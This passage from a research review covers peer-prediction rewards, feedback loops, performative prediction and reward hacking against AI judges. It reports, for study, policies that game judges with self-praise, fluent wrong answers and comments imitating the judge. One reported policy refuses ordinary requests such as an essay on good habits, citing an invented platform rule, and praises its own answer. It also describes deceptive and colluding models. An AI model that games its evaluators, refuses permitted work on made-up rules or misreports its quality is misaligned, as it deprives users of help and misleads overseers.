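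In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an AI judge with 7 billion parameters. It had little effect on an undamaged Llama, so the experiment is evidence that peer prediction can undo deception, but not that it can make an honest model more accurate.

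Peer prediction also did well at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the source because it can't solve the question itself, so a misleading source harms its predictions more.

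Results on correctness were weaker. With a half-billion-parameter expert, the scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was right. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary judge of that size. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some gold labels to find out whether the method works for her subject and choice of expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert on a small set of tasks with known answers.

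They also prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward, provided that all the models share the same prior beliefs. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Gao and colleagues, because the proof assumes that each model has only one private answer to each question, which it can report or distort, and no second signal such as an essay's length. If such a signal were added, honest reports that match 80% of the time would earn about 0.19 on average under the logarithmic formula, while reports based on length would earn 0.69 once the expert had learned the convention.

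Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover a single deceiver and leave out collusion. They ran some first tests of collusion with groups of four models. When Mistral-7B was the expert and at least two models were deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable. With three deceivers the raw scores were mixed, but on the whole a model would still have earned more by answering honestly, as long as the others' answers stayed the same. Because that comparison changes only one model's behaviour, it doesn't show that a colluding group would break up. The slides propose using a large and diverse group of models, which Qiu and colleagues describe as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution.

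### A truth serum as a training reward

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, put a peer-prediction formula directly into GRPO. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer that the user seems to want. Their reward is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. The model answers a true/false question 64 times, and each time it also predicts how people will answer. Each response earns

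log(share who gave this answer ÷ share predicted for it) + a score for the accuracy of its own prediction

If 60% of the responses are "true" when the group predicted 40%, answering "true" scores about 0.41 on the first term and answering "false" scores about -0.41. Even a popular answer therefore gets a positive score on this term only if it is more popular than the group predicted.

On SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of answers that changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers had a similar effect. Accuracy without pressure barely changed, so the reward seems to have helped the model keep its existing answers under pressure without teaching it anything new. The reward had little effect on three of the other four models in the true/false test, but all five took longer to change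 their positions in a second test with repeated pushback.

The reward has its own bad equilibria. A group that gives one answer unanimously, and predicts that it will, gets zero reward and learns nothing further. In one run without the prediction score, the model collapsed onto a single answer. A group that reverses every answer gets the same reward as an honest one. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to reach that state, because the model starts near honesty and the states in between get a lower reward.

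They also tried a "robust" version of the formula, which has a stronger theoretical guarantee because it makes honesty an equilibrium even in small groups. It didn't reduce sycophancy significantly, and in its plain form sycophancy went up. Peer truth serum, which has the weakest guarantee of the formulas they tried, worked about as well as the original. They suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers is what matters in training. That is a guess, since they ran each formula only once, on one dataset, but the results suggest that an equilibrium proof is a poor guide to how a model will behave after training.

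## Theory: rankings and ratings that feed back into themselves

The agents in the previous models react to signals without changing the source of later signals. Deployed systems often change that source. Answers that win comparisons shape how a developer trains the next model, a highly ranked item gets clicks that keep it highly ranked, and a model's predictions alter the data used to retrain it. Some of these loops correct early mistakes, while others preserve or enlarge them.

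### Winning a comparison

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models an evaluator who has to choose between two speakers. In its application to AI, one speaker is a *grounded* system, which has the document or tool a question calls for and so knows the answer. The other is an *ungrounded* system, which knows nothing about the answer but can produce a plausible one. Each system earns 1 if the evaluator picks it and 0 if she doesn't. She wants to pick the grounded system but can't see which one it is.

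The true answer is a number between −1 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The evaluator, a human in this application, has a rough estimate that is off by at most 0.25, though the model allows other margins. She can rule out any answer further than 0.25 from her estimate. If only one answer remains, it came from the grounded system. If both remain, she has to break the tie without further evidence.

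If she breaks ties by tossing a coin, a guess between −0.5 and 0.5 passes her test 25% of the time and a guess of 1 passes only 12.5% of the time, so the ungrounded system does best by giving moderate answers. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy, because these are the answers the evaluator is most inclined to accept. In the equilibrium they construct, she breaks ties in favour of the more extreme answer, with a probability that rises from 50% near 0 to 92% at 1 or −1. This makes every guess equally good for the ungrounded system, which then spreads its guesses over the whole range.

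Her preference for extreme answers doesn't give the grounded system a reason to exaggerate, because the truth always passes her test and any other answer might fail. That risk outweighs anything exaggeration could gain in ties. The evaluator picks the grounded system about 89% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other selection rule could do better, and neither could a longer debate between the two systems. With these numbers, though, her rule does only about one percentage point better than breaking ties with a coin toss, and the grounded system gains nothing by lying under either rule.

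The ungrounded system returns to moderate answers if true answers cluster near the middle, or if the evaluator trusts it more than its rival from the start. It also does so if the evaluator scores each answer by how likely it is to be grounded, because two plausible answers then get equal scores.

A system that knows the truth has reason to move its answer away from it if it can predict the evaluator's mistake and the evaluator doesn't correct for that mistake. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is closer to its own estimate. The true answer is 0.8, but the judge leans toward the middle and estimates 0.4. The ungrounded rival guesses at random between −1 and 1. An honest answer of 0.8 wins only 60% of the time, because 40% of the rival's guesses are closer to 0.4. An answer of 0.4 always wins. This can't happen in Hörner and Onuchic's model, because the evaluator's errors are as likely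 to be too high as too low, and she knows how large they might be.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the general point with a football referee who earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms. The referee does best by reporting what he believes, even though he is sometimes wrong. If the reviewers make mistakes, they may reward dishonesty. Competition need not be a problem in itself. *WOMAC* (2025) proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium in a contest scored against the truth, under common assumptions about what the forecasters know.

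Hörner and Onuchic's result also holds if both systems are imperfectly informed, as long as the weaker one's information is a garbled version of the stronger one's. Their proof doesn't cover two systems with independent evidence, which may be the more realistic case for models from different developers. There are also many equilibria, and they select the best one for the evaluator. In another equilibrium, both systems ignore the question and the evaluator picks at random. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium training would reach.

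### Popularity that produces popularity

Suppose two songs on a website have one download each. Every visitor listens to one song, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far, and downloads it if she likes it. If visitors like both songs equally often, mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The shares eventually settle, but every final split is equally likely, so one song may end up with 95% of downloads through early luck alone.

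Now suppose that visitors like one song 50% of the time and the other 40%. The better song eventually takes over, but this can take a very long time. If the worse song starts with 100 downloads and the better one with 10, and both grow at their expected rates, the worse song stays ahead until each has about a million downloads.

The better song may never catch up if exposure depends only on rank. Suppose the top song gets 80% of listens, however small its lead, and listeners download the worse song 40% of the time and the better one 50% of the time. If the worse song is on top, it gains 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 downloads per visitor, while the better one gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. But the better song will overtake it if more than 18% of visitors ignore the ranking, listen to both songs and download the better one. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this can build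 on itself, as each independent choice gives later visitors another reason to choose the better option.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested such a loop on 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers and young adults. Visitors to the study's site, Music Lab, could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. A fifth of them saw nothing about other people's choices. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and each song's popularity developed separately in each world. The study used downloads by the group that saw no counts as a measure of quality.

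There were two experiments, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in each independent group. In the first, the songs appeared in random order next to their download counts. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the site sorted songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Comparing the two experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within each one, because the share of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues doubt this had a substantial effect.

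*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the data and split each choice into two steps: listening to a song and deciding whether to download it. Popularity affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they then downloaded them. Quality probably kept some influence because a popular song still had to please each listener. An AI agent that picks software by its download count, without testing it, skips that second step.

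False popularity can also become real. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity. Most songs then moved toward their false positions, though the inversion did not last across the market as a whole. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on more than 100,000 comments at a discussion site. Comments that started with one fake up-vote attracted more up-votes than untouched ones. A fake down-vote also attracted more down-votes, but other users added enough up-votes to cancel the effect. Users there corrected unfair criticism better than unfair praise, so a feedback loop may be more vulnerable to errors in one direction than in the other.

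### Predictions that change the data

A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges her a high interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. When the bank retrains on its loan records, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one.

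Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model fits D(θ) better, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data that result from its own use.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how these can differ. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. After observing 70%, the forecaster predicts 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. The next forecasts are 74% and 74.8%, and they converge on 75%. A 75% forecast is stable because the event then happens 75% of the time.

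But a forecast of about 83% has a lower expected squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188). The event then happens only 77% of the time, so this forecast is less accurate about the true chance. It scores better because it pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the model's measured error is as low as possible. A model that lowered its error by causing more defaults would be worse for the bank's customers.

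Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. γ is how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and β limits how sharply its slope changes when the model or the data change. In the forecasting example, each round cuts the distance to 75% by four-fifths.

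Retraining may never settle if the data change too much in response to the model. For example, a navigation app's forecast of a clear road could attract enough drivers to block it, while a forecast of a jam could keep them away. A model retrained each day on the previous day's traffic would then be wrong every day. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can also fail to converge if the loss isn't curved or smooth enough, even when the data respond only slightly. When the loss is well behaved and the data respond little, the stable and optimal models are close together.

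*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, also stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any assumption fails. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have the required curvature, so for language models the condition offers intuition but no guarantee.

### Beliefs that are never tested

A stable model fits the data that its own use produces, but it may be badly wrong about everything else. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a similar idea from game theory, each agent does what is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything the agent observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose a judge rejects every proof that uses an unfamiliar method, and the developer collects gold labels only for the proofs the judge accepts. The judge can have a perfect record on these labels while rejecting many correct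 proofs. Spot checks would reveal this only if they included rejected proofs.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen in radiology. Doctors who rely on an AI system could lose practice and stop catching its errors. If the system then learns from the suggestions they confirm, those errors never show up as errors in its training data.

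Even testing the neglected cases may not help if the agent can't represent the right explanation. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related concept, the Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which an agent settles on whichever of its available explanations best fits the data that its own behaviour generates. Its example is a model that can't distinguish approval from correctness. Flattering answers earn approval, which the model treats as evidence that they were correct, so it keeps flattering. Depending on the rewards, the theory predicts either steady sycophancy or endless switching between behaviours, and the paper reports that experiments on six model families match these predictions. The theory makes the strong assumption that a language model forms beliefs about the world and acts optimally on them.

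### Training on generated data

Developers also train models on text and ratings that earlier models generated. The effect depends on what happens to the real data. Suppose a simple model estimates the average of a quantity from 100 real measurements, with an expected squared error of v. It then generates 100 artificial measurements around its estimate, the next model learns from those alone, and so on. Sampling error adds another v to the expected squared error in each generation, so the fiftieth model's is 50v. Researchers call this kind of degradation *model collapse*.

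If the developer keeps all the earlier data and adds each new batch to the pool, the second batch makes up only half of the pool, the third only a third, and so on. The expected squared error is then

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds about 1.64v, however many generations follow.

Keeping old data works less well against an error that every model shares. Suppose each model also generates measurements that are, on average, too high by b. By the fiftieth generation, the estimate is too high by 49b if each batch replaces the last, and by about 3.5b if the developer keeps everything. The second error still grows without limit, because the real measurements become an ever smaller share of the pool.

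A constant share of real data does put a limit on the bias. Suppose a developer refits a judge every round on a mixture of ratings. A share *a* are gold labels, and the rest are AI ratings that repeat the previous judge's error and add a bias of b. Then

new error = (1 − a) × (old error + b)

and the error settles at

b(1 − a) ÷ a

The judge's error settles at *b* when half the labels are gold and at 9*b* when a tenth are. With no gold labels, it grows by *b* every round without limit. If *a* is the share of gold labels, the data move by 1 − *a* for each unit of change in the judge. Under squared error, Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence therefore holds whenever *a* is above zero.

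Once the judge's ratings are 9b too high, more rounds of the same retraining would change nothing. Nine-tenths of its training ratings are too high by 10b and the rest are correct, so their average error is also 9b. The error builds up slowly. It is only 1.7b after two rounds and takes seven to get halfway to 9b, so an early test would understate the eventual error. The developer could make better use of her gold labels by comparing them with AI ratings of the same outputs, estimating b from the difference, and subtracting it.

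The calculation assumes that b stays the same, which is optimistic if a policy is training against the judge at the same time. The policy may learn to produce the outputs that the judge overrates most, so that the AI ratings enlarge the old error instead of repeating it. If the ratings multiply the old error by 1.25 each round before adding b, the error stays bounded only if more than a fifth of the labels are gold, so a tenth is no longer enough. Only experiments that refresh a judge during training can show how large this multiplier is in practice.

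## Training experiments: a model rewarded by a fixed AI judge

Most training experiments keep the judge fixed and train only the policy. This is simpler than repeatedly refitting the judge on its own ratings, which can make its errors grow from round to round. A fixed judge makes the same errors throughout training, but the policy can learn to produce the answers that the judge gets wrong.

A judge's score can be modelled as true quality + bias + noise, which helps to explain how training can raise the score without making answers more accurate. Noise doesn't favour any kind of answer, so its effects mostly cancel out over many updates. A bias is tied to a feature of the text, such as self-praise, so it pushes every update in the same direction. Suppose a judge adds 0.6 points for a correct answer and 0.2 for self-praise, and a policy praises itself in a tenth of its answers. Praising itself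 in every answer would raise its average score by 0.18. To gain as much from better mathematics, it would have to answer another 30% of the questions correctly. Training favours whichever change raises the score faster, and the easier change often leads to *judge exploitation*, in which training makes the judge accept more outputs that the gold label marks as wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested their equation by adding a known bias to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and gave it a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed layout, a blessing, or self-praise. They tried each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced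 the feature.

Exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because reinforcing those answers also made the feature more common. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. With a bonus for self-praise, its score fell to 36.1. With bonuses for particular words or for blessings, it scored 44.4 and 43.2, still higher than before training but without most of the improvement.

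### Quality that rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against a small model's score and treated the large model's score as true quality.

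They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. For each, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as its probabilities for different texts change. If d is the square root of this divergence, their results fit

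best-of-n: gain in quality = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. With best-of-n, the gain in quality peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a smaller gain, about 1.16, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

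Noise alone wouldn't produce this fall. If noise varies as much as quality does, and both follow a bell curve, answers that score two points above average are, on average, one point above average in quality, so quality rises half as fast as the score and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, longer answers might be better within the usual range of lengths, and the reward model might keep rewarding length well beyond that range.

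Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall or made it milder. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more comparisons help, with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of true quality. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A developer who allows more divergence than her comparisons support risks making the policy worse.

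### More convincing answers

Some of the 2026 experiments don't show the initial rise in quality. The judge in these experiments is often an ordinary language model that is asked whether an answer is correct but isn't given a reference answer.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math questions and judge its own answers, then trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one it had accepted over the one it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low because the required answer format left almost no room for reasoning. Training also changed the model's judging, but the share of wrong answers accepted by an unchanged copy of the original model rose too, from 65% to 89%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by three percentage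 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy didn't grow.

That gap depends on the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts as right:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy. When Zhou let the models write out their reasoning, accuracy was 76% to 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In one of these tests, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

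In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate judges that stayed fixed. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Each of the twelve combinations of policy and judge ran with two to four random seeds. The judge saw the question and the solution, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" as the verdict on the final answer. Wang measured accuracy on 200 questions not used in training.

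The table gives results for six of the cells and for two control policies trained on gold labels. The arrows in the middle columns show the change from the start of training to step 150, and the last column gives the average over steps 101 to 150.

| Source of reward | Policy | Held-out accuracy | Held-out answers accepted | Wrong training answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 99% |
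| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 54% |
| Gold labels | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – | – |
| Gold labels | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – | – |

Averaged over seeds, none of the twelve cells gained more than 0.04 in accuracy at any point. On a larger test of 500 questions, training with gold labels improved the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 0.054, so a better reward would have helped it. Gold labels improved the 0.5B policy's accuracy by 0.022, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, since training with perfect rewards did hardly better. But the gold-trained policy didn't get worse either, so the judges do seem to have caused the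 falls to 9% and 2%.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions. One was for a problem in which three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

The accuracy figures above are for greedy answers, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. During training, models pick words partly at random, and the accuracy of these sampled answers rose in eleven of the twelve cells before falling. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's sampled answers to held-out questions were 13 points more accurate, while its greedy answers had hardly changed. Training had mostly made the policy give its most common answer more consistently. So whether the older curve of rising and falling quality reappears depends partly on how one measures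 quality, and a developer who watched only the sampled answers could easily mistake the early rise for an improvement in mathematical ability.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Exploitation may be worse with weak judges because their own ability is low, or because they are little or no more capable than the policy. The difference matters to a developer whose policies keep improving. If exploitation depends on the judge's own ability, she can keep using a good judge, but if it depends on the judge's lead over the policy, every improvement in the policy makes the same judge less safe.

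Experiments with a single policy can't separate the two explanations, because a stronger judge also has a larger lead over the policy. Wang therefore compared judge-policy pairs with different policies. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, both in size and in a measure of skill. Yet the 3B judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100%, a threshold Wang had set in advance, about 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge's did. If the lead were decisive, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach that threshold. A second comparison gave a result in the same direction.

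Wang measured each judge's ability before training by how often it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across all twelve cells, judges with higher ability ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation for the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30.

This doesn't rule out the lead as an explanation, because the uncertainty is large enough that the difference between the two correlations could be zero. The twelve cells aren't independent trials, because they share judges and policies. Wang also calculated the lead from the same measure of judge ability, adjusted for which of two policies was being trained. Neither explanation clearly correlated with how soon exploitation began. A judge's size is an unreliable guide to its ability. Larger judges did better within each model family, but among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rise in false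 positives ranged from 37% to 85% of the largest possible rise.

Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the questions about as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that became clearly more accurate than its judge. They trained a model of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The study is mainly about debate training as a remedy for reward hacking, but these results come from its baseline, which had no such protection. The policy's accuracy began slightly below the judge's 67%, peaked at 72.6%, and then declined as the reward kept rising. A policy trained on true answers reached 77.3%.

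Up to the peak, this policy got more than half of the improvement that true answers gave. It then learned to influence the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy exploited a weaker version of the judge sooner. That fits both explanations, since weakening the judge also reduces its lead.

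### Which errors a policy finds first

A judge can have many faults that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which fault a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematics, such as stray symbols or a bare claim to be correct. Some judges accept such answers even when given the correct answer for comparison.

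Under GRPO, a faulty pattern can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define

exposure = share of answers that show the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

The expected number of rewards for a pattern in a training step is the number of answers in the step, times the fraction that contain the pattern, times the fraction of those that fool the judge. The runs used 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time would receive about six rewards per step. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time would receive about two, so the first should spread sooner even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

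Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, almost never produced these patterns by itself. The researchers found 19 examples in 174,760 answers, and no pattern took hold within 300 steps in control runs without any intervention. To introduce the patterns before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across random seeds so that every pattern was used at each share. In total, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples.

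Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's tendency to produce it did so in 2. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (98% against 93%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard questions, and the other in one of three.

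The false-positive rate works better for the easier task of telling exploited patterns from unexploited ones. In the 24 runs with the study's four core judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure 97% of the time. So testing the judge alone is still useful, though it often gives the wrong answer about which pattern will spread first.

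Exposure also predicted well in two further tests. In the first, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure's prediction was correct in all six runs. In the second, they repeated four of the main runs with a rule blocking one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern to be exploited in three of them. Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first pattern has spread. In several runs, that pattern later gave way to one that the judge accepted more often.

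All the exploitation happened on hard questions, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before the study. On these, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training. Because few answers in a group were accepted, each accepted one earned a large advantage, 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions, solved five to seven times in eight, the judges accepted nearly two-thirds of the answers, and an accepted one earned only 0.7 to 0.8. Actually solving the question was also a more reliable way to earn reward there. A pattern that fools the judge 50% of the time does better than the average answer when 20% of answers pass, but worse when 65% do. The hard and easy questions came partly from different sources, which may explain some of the difference, but the results match what GRPO's formula predicts.

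It is less clear how to calculate exposure for the fluent mistakes in Wang's runs. A researcher can list empty answers in advance and count them, but a plausible arithmetic mistake can take many forms.

### Checklists with missing items

For open-ended tasks, developers often score responses with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. A judge, often called a verifier in this research, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that this lets a model make up for missing something critical by meeting easier criteria. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care and 2 points for each of five minor details. A response with the warning and two details would earn 9 of the 15 points, while a response with all five details but no warning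 would earn 10.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). For comparison, three frontier reference models graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met were rejected by all three reference models.

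With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On responses from the untrained policy, only about 10% of the weak judge's medical verdicts had credited a criterion that most of the reference models rejected, so an ordinary test of the judge would have given little warning. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. With the weak medical judge, the share rose by almost the same amount for the 14B and 32B policies as for the 7B policy. The judges often made simple mistakes, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part requirement, assuming that it had made a point it only implied, or giving credit for the right general topic.

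A better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference models compare the untrained policy with the one trained under the strong medical judge. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored about one point higher for completeness, but nearly one point lower for factual correctness and three lower for conciseness.

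The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each training setup only once.

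Both comparisons also use AI models as the reference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks how often a training judge credits criteria that a stronger judge rejects, cautions that the stronger judge is not ground truth. An experiment with reasoning judges shows how much this can matter.

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that give a score immediately with judges that first write out their reasoning. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the smaller judges' scores as rewards.

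Policies trained with the immediate judges followed the older pattern. Most eventually earned close to the full 9 points from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. For policies trained with the reasoning judges, scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000.

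The researchers then read more than 100 answers from one policy, trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added a favourable assessment of its own answer. When asked for an essay on good habits, for example, it replied that the platform prohibited writing essays. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this strategy.

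The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the same part and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard questions, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. Policies trained from the other two models scored lower on the benchmark, so training with a reasoning judge doesn't always produce this strategy.

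Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers would not have predicted these results. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with it slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect), but only the smaller judge produced policies with lasting high scores. Reasoning judges also had to learn from the gold judge's written reasoning, since those trained only to match its scores led to the usual rise and fall in scores. This may be because imitating the gold judge's reasoning also passed on its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge could fool the gold judge too.

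For the other results that use an AI model to measure truth, this means a falling score is good evidence of a problem, but a rising score is weaker evidence of improvement. The mathematics experiments are more reliable here because they compare final answers with an answer key.

### From small models to frontier models

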